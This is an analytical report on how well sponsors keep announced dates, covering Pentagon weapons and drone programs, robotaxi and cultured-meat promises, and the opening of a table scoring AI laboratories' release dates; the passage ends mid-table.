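GAO's 2026 assessment lists three more programs that their sponsors had ended or were about to end: the Army's M-10 Booker, the Navy's Constellation-class frigate, and OCX, a ground control system for the GPS satellites. Three out of roughly a hundred programs is not a usable cancellation rate, because it covers a single year and many of the programs had already reached initial operational capability (IOC), so they could no longer be canceled before delivering it.

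GAO attributes all three to long delays caused by development problems the programs could not overcome, but this explanation fits some better than others.

The Booker, a light armored vehicle with a tank-like gun, was meant to support infantry and had spent more than seven years in development when it was cancelled. The Pentagon's memo of April 2025 described the cancellation as part of an effort to stop buying obsolete systems and to cut ineffective or redundant programs. If the memo is right, the Army no longer wanted the vehicle. Even if the memo is wrong, the cancellation is almost no evidence about when such a vehicle is possible, since armies have been building light tanks for about a century.

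The Navy's Constellation-class frigate is a clearer case of a program that could not keep its schedule. The Navy had planned to buy at least 20 ships and had ordered six by the end of fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Constellation (FFG-62) and FF(X) Class Frigate Programs* (2026). In November 2025 it cancelled the last four, before the shipyard had begun building any of them. By then the first ship's expected delivery had slipped by more than three years, from September 2026 to late 2029 (Naval News, *Constellation-class Frigate Program Cancelled, U.S. Navy Looking for Faster Procurement of Alternatives*, 2025). GAO blames years of unstable design, and had earlier urged the Navy to consider finishing the design before starting the second ship.

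Navy Secretary John Phelan said a key factor in the cancellation was "the need to grow the fleet faster", Fabey reports in *US Navy cancels work on final four frigates under contract*. So the Navy still needed frigates, and it gave up on this program because it was too slow. When the official reasons for a cancellation are vague, it helps to check whether the sponsor looks for a replacement. A sponsor that immediately seeks the same thing elsewhere has probably lost confidence in the program. However, frigates are old technology, and the lesson here is about managing a design.

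The first two Constellations may still be delivered. Work on them continued after the announcement, but in March 2026 senior Navy officials told GAO that the Navy had directed the shipyard to pause material orders for both ships while it reviewed them. A forecast about the first ship's delivery would still have been unresolved then, even though the program as planned had ended.

OCX came closest to entering service. It was due in 2016, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system citing insurmountable challenges* (2026). The Space Force formally accepted it from the contractor, Raytheon, in July 2025, nine years late, and then began testing it with the satellites, ground stations and receivers it had to work with. The tests revealed problems in so many functions that the officer in charge judged that putting OCX into service would endanger the existing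 GPS. The Pentagon cancelled it on 17 April 2026, after spending about $6.27 billion, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). Raytheon's parent company responded that Raytheon had "delivered the system in 2025", which is true under the contract.

Of the three, OCX is the most plausible case of technical failure. It failed at integration, when a finished product has to work with everything around it, after passing a milestone that many people would have counted as the capability's arrival. Anyone judging the schedule in the summer of 2025 would have recorded a late success.

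Some of the improvement promised from OCX came instead from upgrades to the old control system it was meant to replace. The Space Force had spent ten years making these upgrades because OCX was so late, and they made it easier to give up on OCX. In November 2026 the Space Force asked companies about a contract, to be awarded in mid-2028, to maintain the GPS ground systems and keep upgrading them as new satellites come into service, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026). A forecast that the GPS satellites would get better ground control has therefore partly come true, even though OCX will never run them.

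## Have dates for military robots and military AI been kept?

The Pentagon has missed most of its best-known dates for military robots and AI, but not always because the machines didn't work. In the 1980s the technology wasn't good enough. Later, the armed services often chose to buy something else, or manufacturers could not build the machines fast enough. In one recent case, whether the Pentagon met its date depends partly on whether a signed contract counts as delivery.

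### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 DARPA published *Strategic Computing*, a ten-year plan to develop machines that could see, reason and understand speech. The program cost about $1 billion by the time it ended in 1993. DARPA chose one showpiece for each service: a self-driving scout vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for Navy commanders. The plan set milestones with dates for each.

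The vehicle met DARPA's goal of following a road in 1985. In May of that year, the robot, built by Martin Marietta, drove itself about a kilometer along a road near Denver at 3 km/h. By 1987 it could reach about 20 km/h. But shadows and changing light confused its vision system, and it was much slower off the road, where a scout vehicle has to work. DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s without a vehicle that the Army could use.

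The early success was weak evidence that the later dates would be met, because the later steps were much harder. Finding the edges of a paved road is far simpler than telling a bush from a boulder. Robot vehicles first completed a long desert course in October 2005, when five of them finished a 132-mile race organized by DARPA. That was 22 years after the plan came out, which gives a schedule ratio of about 2.2 if the race counts as arrival. Counting it is generous, since DARPA gave the teams the route beforehand and the vehicles did not face enemy fire.

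The pilot's assistant was working in flight simulators by the early 1990s but never reached fighter squadrons. The Navy got more out of the program. Staff at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii used a system that tracked which ships were ready and suggested substitutes when one dropped out. The system was useful, but its job was much narrower than the one described in the 1983 plan, which was to forecast events in a battle and propose what to do. In their 2002 history of the program, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put much of the blame on DARPA's failure to connect the many useful components it paid for into an intelligent machine.

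### A goal written into law

In October 2000, Congress made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to field enough unmanned, remotely controlled technology that one-third of deep-strike aircraft would be unmanned by 2010 and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The goal, set in section 220 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2001, required only remote control, a much lower bar than the one DARPA had set itself. Even so, the deep-strike fleet had no unmanned aircraft in 2010, and the Army's combat units had no unmanned fighting vehicles in 2015.

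For aircraft, the main failure was in purchasing. Predator drones were firing missiles in Afghanistan by late 2001, and an experimental unmanned jet, the X-45A, dropped a guided bomb in a test in 2004. In 2006 the Pentagon ended the joint Air Force and Navy program meant to turn such jets into combat aircraft. Counting every armed drone would have brought the Air Force closer to one-third by 2010, but those drones were slow and propeller-driven, and would not have lasted long in the defended airspace that deep strike usually involves.

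The military services' preferences seem to have mattered a good deal. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) quotes Robert Gates, the defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, who could not understand why he had "such a hard time persuading the Air Force leadership" that drones belonged in its future. It also describes how the Navy began developing a carrier-based drone for surveillance and strike, lowered its requirements, and eventually turned it into a refueling tanker, the MQ-25. The usual explanation is cultural resistance, though Hicks and Sherman accept that the tanker may have been the wiser choice. Both worked at the Pentagon during parts of this history, and Kathleen Hicks later ran a drone initiative as deputy defense secretary, so they are well informed but not neutral.

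It is harder to tell why the ground goal was missed. The Army sent thousands of small robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly to inspect and disarm bombs, so it was willing to buy unmanned vehicles that worked. Future Combat Systems, the main program that could have met the goal, was supposed to supply larger ones but was cancelled. Driving off-road without a crew was also still difficult, so technology and purchasing probably both contributed.

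These two misses could mislead a forecaster. The law set a target for a share of a fleet, and fleets change slowly because a bomber can stay in service for half a century. To reach one-third in ten years, the Air Force would have had to retire many working aircraft or buy many new ones, however good the drones were.

### Replicator

Replicator is a closer test, because it set a short deadline and relied mostly on machines that already existed. Hicks announced it on 28 August 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense said the goal was to field thousands of "attritable autonomous systems" within 18 to 24 months, across several domains such as air and sea. Attritable means cheap enough that a commander can accept losing some. According to Air University, the Air Force's education center, Hicks said in August 2024 that the deadline was the end of August 2025 and that the work was on track.

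The two-year limit came largely from the budget calendar. Hicks and Sherman explain that a new program normally has to wait about two years for money, and that Hicks's team wanted results within that gap. Advisers then checked whether existing or proposed budgets included enough suitable systems. Their analysis helped produce the phrase "multiple thousands in multiple domains". The team considered feasibility, but it asked what could fit into 24 months rather than how long the job would take.

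In October 2023, the military analyst Bill Greenwalt told a House hearing that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines" except in very limited circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Congress included more than $200 million for Replicator in the fiscal 2024 defense bill, but only in March 2024, nearly seven months into the 24-month schedule. Deliveries began a couple of months later.

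It is hard to establish what existed at the deadline. T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase of Replicator at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said his team had delivered "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the time he left in the early summer of 2025, and that thousands more were on contract. Pentagon officials would not give DefenseScoop any further figures for its article *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The Pentagon's inspector general evaluated whether the first systems met the needs of commanders in the Pacific, but the report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), is classified and has no redacted version.

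The Congressional Research Service states that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025. This figure comes from one former official, Allen, so it is not an independent count, and his figure stops in June, two or three months before the deadline. Even so, the Pentagon likely missed its target. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means at most 999, it would have had to deliver more than 1,000 systems in those last months, which is more than it had delivered in total until then.

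Hicks and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough in time, and that the Pentagon may have reached the goal in the months afterwards. Replicator therefore probably missed its deadline, but without an arrival date, a forecaster can't tell by how much or calculate a schedule ratio.

One way Replicator's supporters can call it a success is to count contracts. Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, describes the deadline as one to "procure" thousands of drones, and having thousands on contract might satisfy that. But official statements used a stricter word. A release carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command in late 2024 gave the goal as "fielding" them "to warfighters by August of 2025", so drones still in production would not count.

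The other defense is that Replicator was also meant to change how the Pentagon buys new technology. Supporters say it succeeded in this, according to The Washington Times (2025). There is some evidence for their claim. Replicator survived a change of administration, and in July 2025 Congress passed a package with billions of dollars for similar systems. Hicks had also talked about removing barriers to innovation from the beginning, so supporters did not invent this aim after the deadline. But the aim had no number or date, and it can't be used to resolve a forecast about fielded drones.

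The causes of the shortfall are mixed. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation that described both technical failures and buying mistakes. A BlackSea Technologies unmanned boat went adrift when its steering failed, and technical problems delayed the launch of an Anduril drone. The software to let different drones work together also came late. The Pentagon did not announce it until November 2024, as part of the second group of systems, nine months before the deadline. Individual drones could be useful without this software, but a large mixed force needed it.

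The public goal also set no minimum level of autonomy. Drones that each needed an operator would have counted the same as drones that could coordinate an attack themselves. Even a clear success would therefore have shown more about production than about AI.

### A tanker, a submarine and a robot wingman

Two larger Navy programs have run late for reasons that have little to do with machine intelligence. When Boeing won the contract for the MQ-25 tanker in 2018, the Navy aimed for initial operational capability (IOC) in 2024. GAO's 2026 assessment records a delay of two and a half years. Program officials blamed difficulty building the first test aircraft and qualifying parts. A machinists' strike at Boeing's St. Louis plant in late 2025 then added an estimated seven months to the production of test aircraft.

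The Navy's version of the MQ-25 first flew in April 2026, just after the January-to-March window that officials had given GAO, and won approval to start production in May. A prototype owned by Boeing had already refueled a Navy fighter in the air in June 2021, so a forecaster could have known nearly five years earlier that an unmanned aircraft could do the job. The Navy plans to finish development testing in early 2028 and cybersecurity testing in October 2028, by which time it will already be building aircraft.

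Orca is an unmanned submarine about the size of a railroad car, intended mainly for laying mines. The Navy originally expected the first of five in December 2020. It received a test vehicle in December 2023 and the first prototype in September 2025. The prototype arrived 79 months after the construction contract of February 2019 instead of the planned 22, a schedule ratio of about 3.6, compared with an average of 1.3 for large weapons programs.

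GAO attributes the delay to trouble finding materials and building the pressure vessels that protect equipment at depth. To save time, the Navy had used software that Boeing had already written for an earlier undersea vehicle, but this left the Navy unable to inspect the software or change it without Boeing. The other four vehicles are due by January 2027, more than a year later than the date GAO reported in 2025. The Navy accepted the first one before everything in the contract was ready, so that sea trials could begin. That was probably sensible, but it makes the delivery date look slightly better than it is.

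Some recent delay comes from the Navy's leadership rather than its contractors. In September 2025 the Navy secretary paused all new purchasing decisions on robotic and autonomous systems while officials planned a reorganization, and they were still writing the plan in January 2026. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls on the Navy to fix leadership and organizational problems to meet urgent needs. A forecast based only on how well the vehicles work would miss this kind of delay.

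The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters, are the main exception to this record. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril, four months ahead of schedule. The contracts cover the first three batches and at least 150 aircraft, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* presents the early award as a sign that both designs meet demanding requirements. Tests have continued since, and Singsit (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that the General Atomics drone had launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay by early December 2026.

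Reaching the milestone four months early is a good result, but the milestone was the Air Force's own decision to buy the aircraft, which still have to reach squadrons. D'Urso (2026) explains in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* that the Air Force buys the software that flies the missions separately, an approach it calls "software sold separately". In June, Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace were still competing to be the main supplier of that software.

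This arrangement should make the aircraft dates easier to keep, because a software delay need not stop production. It also makes those dates less informative about AI, because the Air Force could receive all 150 aircraft on time, fly them at first with fairly simple autonomy, and improve the software later through updates. Forecasting what the software will be able to do requires a separate question with its own test.

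### Two open tests

The next date for these drones is much more ambitious. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that in September 2026 the Air Force set a target of at least 500 by 2032. Like Replicator's goal, this target is a quantity, so meeting it depends on budgets and factories as well as on whether the aircraft work. It gives an exact number, which Replicator's goal did not, so it will be easier to score if the Air Force publishes its deliveries.

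The Pentagon has also set a date for a new headquarters. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The memo also sets deadlines that forecasters can check long before then, including consultations with Congress by the end of December 2026 and the choice of a commander by 7 January 2027.

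A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress, but the memo says that without legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Officials might therefore declare IOC on time with a commander, a staff and delegated powers, even if the command lacks the legal standing that Hegseth proposed. A useful forecast would define in advance whether that would count as meeting the date. It should also treat the headquarters and the drones separately, since the command could open on schedule without any new drones.

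### Do smaller projects keep their dates?

| Promise | Due | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving Army scout vehicle | Early 1990s | Project ended in the late 1980s | Technology |
| One-third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | 2010 | None | Purchasing |
| One-third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | None in combat units | Technology and purchasing |
| First Orca submarine | December 2020 | September 2025 | Manufacturing |
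| MQ-25 tanker at IOC | 2024 | Two and a half years' delay | Manufacturing |
| Thousands of Replicator systems | August 2025 | Probably hundreds | Manufacturing, purchasing and some technology |
| Production contracts for robot wingmen | About October 2026 | June 2026 | None |

Small, cheap systems have arrived sooner than large ones, but the table gives little reason to think that their sponsors are better at meeting their dates. Replicator delivered its first drones to soldiers within a year of its launch and hundreds within two years, while the Navy waited more than six years for one Orca. But Replicator probably missed its deadline too, because its leaders used how quickly small drones can be fielded to justify a much bolder promise.

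Software-heavy projects have no clear advantage either. The Pacific Fleet's planning aid and the self-driving scout came from the same program and both depended on new software, but only the aid came into real use. It had a narrow job and worked from orderly records about ships, while the scout had to handle whatever lay in front of it.

Seven cases are too few to estimate how often such promises are kept, and because these are well known, embarrassing ones are probably overrepresented. Only a contract award came early, and nothing in the table reached its users on time. But most of the missed dates since 2000 are weak evidence that the technology was late. The Air Force had armed drones nine years before the 2010 deadline, and an unmanned tanker had refueled a fighter three years before the MQ-25 was due in service.

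## Have companies kept their dates for self-driving cars and cultured meat?

Car makers and food start-ups missed nearly all the dates they announced for self-driving cars and cultured meat. Those dates were for technology that did not yet work, whereas most of the military dates missed since 2000 were for machines that already did. The companies' record is therefore a closer guide to what happens when an AI laboratory promises a new ability. Driverless taxis arrived years late, but by late 2026 they were making more than 500,000 trips a week in American cities. Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells without slaughtering the animal, has also gone on sale, but only in tiny quantities.

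### Promises of self-driving cars

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has nobody inside whose job is to take over when the software fails. Companies usually test their cars for years with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel to do that job. Whether a company kept its date often depends on whether rides with a safety driver count.

| Company | Promise made | Promise | In service when due | In service in late 2026 |
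|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (later Waymo) | September 2012 | Ordinary people riding within five years | Volunteers in Phoenix, with safety drivers | Driverless taxis in 15 US cities |
| Nissan | August 2013 | Several self-driving models ready by 2020 | Driver assistance | Driver assistance |
| Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Driver assistance | Over 1,300 robotaxis, mostly in Texas and Florida |
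| Ford | August 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels or pedals in 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers | No robotaxis |
| General Motors (GM) | November 2017 | Taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Rides for staff, with safety drivers | No robotaxis |
| Waymo | March 2018 | Public taxi service in 2018 | A few hundred riders, with safety drivers | Driverless taxis in 15 US cities |
| Waymo | March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | Several hundred cars | About 4,500 vehicles of all makes |
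| Tesla | April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None | Over 1,300 |

People tend to remember the boldest promises, so this list probably makes the industry look worse than a complete one would.

Tesla's 2019 promise of a million robotaxis seemed more plausible at the time than it does now. The company was on course to have sold about a million cars with the cameras and computers it considered sufficient for self-driving, and Elon Musk expected a software update to turn them into taxis that their owners could rent out. Only the software was missing, but Tesla did not carry passengers without an employee in the car until January 2026. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the fleet had passed 1,300 vehicles by early December 2026, about 0.13 percent of a million. A million robotaxis is now one of the targets in the ten-year pay package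 that Tesla's shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025, so the board evidently no longer expects to reach that number within a year.

In between, Musk kept naming new dates. In July 2020 he expected the basic functions of full autonomy by the end of the year. In January 2021, and again in January 2022, he expected Tesla's cars to drive more safely than people by the end of that year. A date that is always about a year away doesn't help a forecaster judge how much work remains.

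Musk's dates became more accurate once the service was close to launching. In January 2025 he said that Tesla would start an unsupervised paid service in Austin that June. A service started that month with 10 to 12 cars, but an employee rode in each one. The first rides without an employee came seven months later, and the whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running that way until August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Musk was much less accurate about expansion. In July 2025 he said the service would probably reach half of the US population by the end of that year, but by then it covered only parts of two metropolitan areas.

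Waymo also only partly kept its 2018 date. It opened a taxi service in the Phoenix area that December, but the cars had safety drivers. It did not offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, although some volunteers had them about a year earlier. GM's subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides in San Francisco to the public in February 2022, but only at night and with a few dozen cars, far below the scale GM had promised. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. Ford had already given up in October 2022, when it stopped supporting Argo AI, the company developing its software.

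The next table compares the companies on one definition of arrival, driverless rides for the general public.

| Company | Promise made | Due by end of | Arrival | Schedule ratio | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM | November 2017 | 2019 | February 2022 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Waymo | March 2018 | 2018 | October 2020 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Tesla | April 2019 | 2020 | January 2026 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Ford | August 2016 | 2021 | Never | None | None |

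These ratios are far above the average of about 1.3 for weapons programs, partly because the companies' plans were so short. Measured in years, GM and Waymo were about as late as the average weapon that started with full development, which arrived two years late. Tesla's ratio understates its delay, because it counts a handful of cars as the arrival of a promised million. For the full million, the ratio had reached 4.5 by December 2026 and was still rising.

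The dates were a poor guide to which company would open a service first. Google and Tesla had both pointed to 2017, but Google's Waymo opened to the public in 2020 and Tesla in 2026. GM had aimed for 2019 and opened about four years before Tesla. A forecaster in late 2017 would have learned more from Waymo's tests, because the company had just announced that it was running cars on public roads in Arizona with nobody at the wheel.

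### Driverless taxis in late 2026

The missed dates for driverless taxis were good evidence against the next date, but weak evidence about whether the technology would ever arrive. A forecaster relying on them in late 2022, when Argo was closing and Tesla's dates were long past, might easily have decided that driverless taxis were not going to work. Waymo's paid trips rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 100,000 that summer, Quartz reported. By November 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 trips a week, according to Sacra, an investment research firm.

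Tesla is still well behind Waymo in driverless miles. Waymo's cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week with no employee aboard in the second quarter of 2026, against 558,000 in Tesla's best week up to late October, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). But Tesla had more driverless vehicles registered in Texas in November, 1,507 to Waymo's 1,321, according to the Chinese news report *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (凤凰网, 2026). The report cautions that a registered car may not yet be carrying passengers.

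Waymo says some companies take so long because they try to turn driver assistance gradually into full self-driving, a plan it calls a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). This would fit Tesla's history. A car that needs help once in a hundred miles seems almost finished to the person sitting in it, but a driverless car has to go many thousands of miles between serious mistakes. Waymo is a competitor, though, and Tesla has made progress since. Its total of unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July 2026 to more than a million in early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

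Even Waymo's taxis sometimes get human help. Remote staff helped the cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A forecast of "full autonomy" that allowed no human help would arguably still be unresolved.

Regulators can also halt a service after it has launched. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had by then banned the company from the state's freeways (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). A forecast that Waymo would offer freeway rides in Los Angeles would have come true in 2025 and stopped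 being true a year later.

In February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company would pass a million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In early November it was giving a little over half that many. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects Waymo to report about 650,000. In California, where Waymo gives most of its rides, September was a record month, but Hubbard found that rides there were 3 percent lower in the third quarter than in the second. Waymo will probably miss its target, but even if it reaches only half, it will have come much closer than Tesla did in 2020.

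Waymo's other goal for 2026 is harder to judge because two sources describe it differently. In December, Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was "laying the early groundwork" for service in over 20 additional cities. Two months later, Claims Journal described a plan to expand testing and launch commercial services across 20 cities. Waymo went from six metropolitan areas in February to 15 cities by the end of October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). That is well short of 20 new cities with paying passengers, but Waymo could meet the December wording by sending cars to map them.

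### Counting predictions about cultured meat

Individual promises like these are easy to cherry-pick. For a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Neil Dullaghan gathered 273 public predictions. *Mother Jones* magazine had compiled 186 of them, mostly from companies and a few researchers. Another 11 came from a charity evaluator, and Dullaghan found 76 while working on a different project. This collection is large, but it is not a random sample either.

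At the first count, in 2021, 84 predictions had resolved, 9 correctly and 75 incorrectly. Dullaghan's breakdown of the failures adds up to 79, apparently because he corrected one category without changing the total, but this hardly affects the result. Most of the predictions were about when cultured meat would be on the market. By January 2022, 90 of these had resolved. Ten were correct, and the other 80 were all too early.

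A sale in Singapore on 19 December 2020 settled most of the cultured meat predictions. A private members' club sold a chicken nugget made of about 70 percent cultured meat, and Eat Just, the American company that made it, lost money on the sale. Counting this as being on the market is lenient. By October 2021 the club had stopped serving the nuggets because of production delays, and volunteers who later tried to order them for delivery failed twice.

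Even with that leniency, the correct predictions are less impressive than the count suggests. Dullaghan lists the first nine:

- three said only that a product was *at least* some number of years away, so they were correct partly because they named no latest date;
- one was Eat Just's announcement, in December 2020, that it would sell the nugget that week;
- one was about a "commercially viable" product, which a nugget sold at a loss may not be;
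- four gave a range or a limit of two to five years and were right.

Of the 65 market predictions that had resolved by then, four were correct, or about 6 percent. Two of those four came from people who worked for nonprofits that promote the technology, rather than for the companies. No one in the dataset correctly predicted sales more than seven years ahead.

The scoring also makes it hard for a prediction to fail by being too late. A prediction of "within five years" counts as a success even if the product comes after one year. The boldest predictions come due first, so the first 90 to resolve probably include a higher share of failures than the whole collection eventually will. These points weaken the figure of 80 out of 90 as a measure of bias, but they can't account for so many misses.

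The press probably made the record look worse by choosing which predictions to report. Reporters are likely to cover a start-up that says its steak will be on sale in two years, but they may never call a biologist who expects it to take 30 years, or the biologist may decline to name a date. The collection is therefore a fair test of the dates that people read in newspapers, but a weaker test of what well-informed people believed at the time.

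The 80 failures also provide much less evidence than 80 independent failures would. In February 2018 Eat Just, then called Just, said it would introduce its first meat by the end of the year. In early 2019 it promised a nugget in Asia that year. It missed both dates for much the same reason. If a company repeats one date in six interviews, a count like this one can record six failures for a single mistake.

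Statisticians adjust for such repetition by calculating an effective sample size. For *n* predictions in groups of *m*, with a correlation of ρ between the errors in each group, it is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If, for illustration, the 90 predictions came from 15 companies with six each, and errors within a company had a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of independent predictions would be 90 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.8), or 18. Even that would be too high, because errors are also linked across companies. They all faced the same problem of growing cells cheaply, and every prediction of a first sale before 2020 was wrong because no company had sold anything by then. The pandemic may also have delayed several companies at once, although it can't explain the dates missed in 2019 or earlier. The dataset is strong evidence about this industry's dates, but for forecasting another technology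 it is closer to one case than to 90.

As with cars, the companies that made early promises were not necessarily the first to market. In January 2016 Memphis Meats said it would have products on the market within five years, but Eat Just made the first sale. In 2018 Memphis Meats promised to be in expensive restaurants by the end of 2019. The company, by then renamed Upside Foods, finally served its chicken in a San Francisco restaurant in July 2023, giving a schedule ratio of about 3.

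### When caution goes too far

This record may make forecasters too pessimistic about cultured meat. In 2022, Rethink Priorities published a forecast based on estimates by five forecasters and one expert. It gave a 9 percent chance that the world would sell more than 50 million metric tons of cultured meat in 2051. Two outside evaluators, an economist with forecasting experience and a biologist who works on growing meat from cells, both later rated the study fairly highly but thought it had understated the technology's prospects.

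Some of their criticism was about method. The forecasters could not discuss and revise their estimates. They also received a table in which a units error made one analysis's price for a key ingredient, a protein that makes cells grow, a thousand times too high. One of the study's two authors replied that this looked like a typo and might have had a small effect, but was not sure it was critical.

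The 9 percent figure also hid a large disagreement, since two of the six people had put the chance above 40 percent. The study combined the estimates with a geometric mean, which pulls the result toward the low ones. If, for example, two people said 40 percent and four said 3 percent, the ordinary average would be about 15 percent, but the geometric mean of their odds would give about 8 percent. Geometric means are a reasonable way to stop one extreme estimate from dominating, but readers who see only the result will think the group was more pessimistic and more united than it was.

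The economist objected more to the study's questions, which concentrated on cheap ground meat for the mass market. New products often start as luxuries, as electric cars did, and become cheaper as production grows. The study also relied on analyses that calculate what meat would cost at assumed ingredient prices. The highest estimates used prices at the time, and the economist thought the study had treated them too much like predictions.

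The biologist pointed out that by August 2025 regulators had approved at least eight products and some companies claimed costs below $20 a kilogram. Linch Zhang, who wrote the study with Dullaghan, had said that prices below $100 would change the forecast. The cost claims deserve some suspicion, because they come from an industry whose dates had been wrong 80 times out of 90. Dullaghan had said that public demonstrations of production above 1,000 tons within two years would change his mind, but three years later there had been none. The economist agreed that production would probably stay below 100,000 tons in 2031, and disagreed mainly about the decades after that.

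Nobody will know who was right about 2051 for a long time, but the argument identifies a real mistake that a forecaster can make after learning that an industry's dates are unreliable. A company taking six years to deliver a product it promised in two doesn't by itself justify adding decades to a forecast of large-scale production. An overly cautious forecast can also be self-fulfilling. The economist believed that the 2022 study had reduced charitable funding for cultured meat, which would make its low forecast more likely to be correct.

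### Are AI models like cars or meat?

Like companies in both industries, AI laboratories announce dates for things that nobody has yet made work, often while they need investors' money. Self-driving cars are the closer comparison because their software is also built with machine learning.

Cultured meat and self-driving taxis differ from AI most obviously in physical production. A company must build large tanks and keep them sterile before it can sell much cultured meat, and Waymo needs cars, depots and maps before it can open in a new city. An AI laboratory needs enormous numbers of chips, but once it has trained a model it can offer it to millions of people within days. Safety approval has also mattered much more for meat and taxis. Federal regulators must clear cultured meat before a company can legally sell it in the United States, and Florida and Alabama still banned its sale in 2024.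 AI models have had no comparable, long-established approval system.

Cost per unit matters for cultured meat, self-driving cars and AI models, but at different stages. Cultured meat that costs a hundred times as much as chicken is of little use to shoppers. Driverless taxis can run at a loss for years if someone funds them. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong. An AI laboratory can demonstrate an ability at a cost that almost no customer would pay, and then try to make it cheaper. High costs therefore delay wide use of a model more than they delay the first demonstration.

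These differences suggest that AI dates should slip less, but Tesla's history is a reason not to rely on that. Its 2019 promise needed almost no new production, because the cars were already on the road or soon would be. Even on the most generous reading, Tesla kept that promise five years late, because the software was not good enough.

How reliable a system has to be may matter more than whether it is physical. According to Hubbard, Waymo reported 201 collisions, including minor bumps, over 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about six per million miles. A taxi company has to reach that sort of standard before it can remove the driver. A laboratory that promises a model able to solve a famous mathematical problem needs to succeed only once, as long as someone can check the answer. The self-driving record is therefore a poor guide to dates for feats of that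 kind, but a better one to dates for AI that works unsupervised where mistakes are serious.

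## Have AI laboratories kept their own dates?

AI laboratories kept 5 of the 15 dates scored below. Most of the late models were only weeks or a few months behind, a much shorter delay than for driverless taxis or weapons. But the laboratories' promises also covered much shorter periods, none longer than about a year. The most ambitious promise to come due so far was OpenAI's automated research intern, and OpenAI itself decided that it had arrived on time.

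### Which promises count

The table includes a promise if the company or its leader publicly gave a date, it is possible to tell whether the event happened, and the date had passed by early December 2026. If a company changed its date, only the first one counts.

Leaders of AI companies often give vague dates like "weeks" or "in the coming months". Here, "weeks" means three weeks, "months" means three months, and "early next year" means by the end of March, unless the company later explained what it meant.

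| Company | Promise | Made | Due | Outcome | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini Ultra model | December 2023 | March 2024 | February 2024 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI | Media Manager, a tool for opting out of AI training | May 2024 | December 2024 | Not released | None |
| OpenAI | New voice mode for a first group of subscribers | May 2024 | June 2024 | July 2024 | 1.6 |
| Apple | More capable Siri | June 2024 | June 2025 | September 2026 | 2.3 |
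| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | June 2024 | December 2024 | November 2024 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Opus | June 2024 | December 2024 | Dropped | None |
| xAI | Grok 3 | July 2024 | December 2024 | February 2025 | 1.3 |
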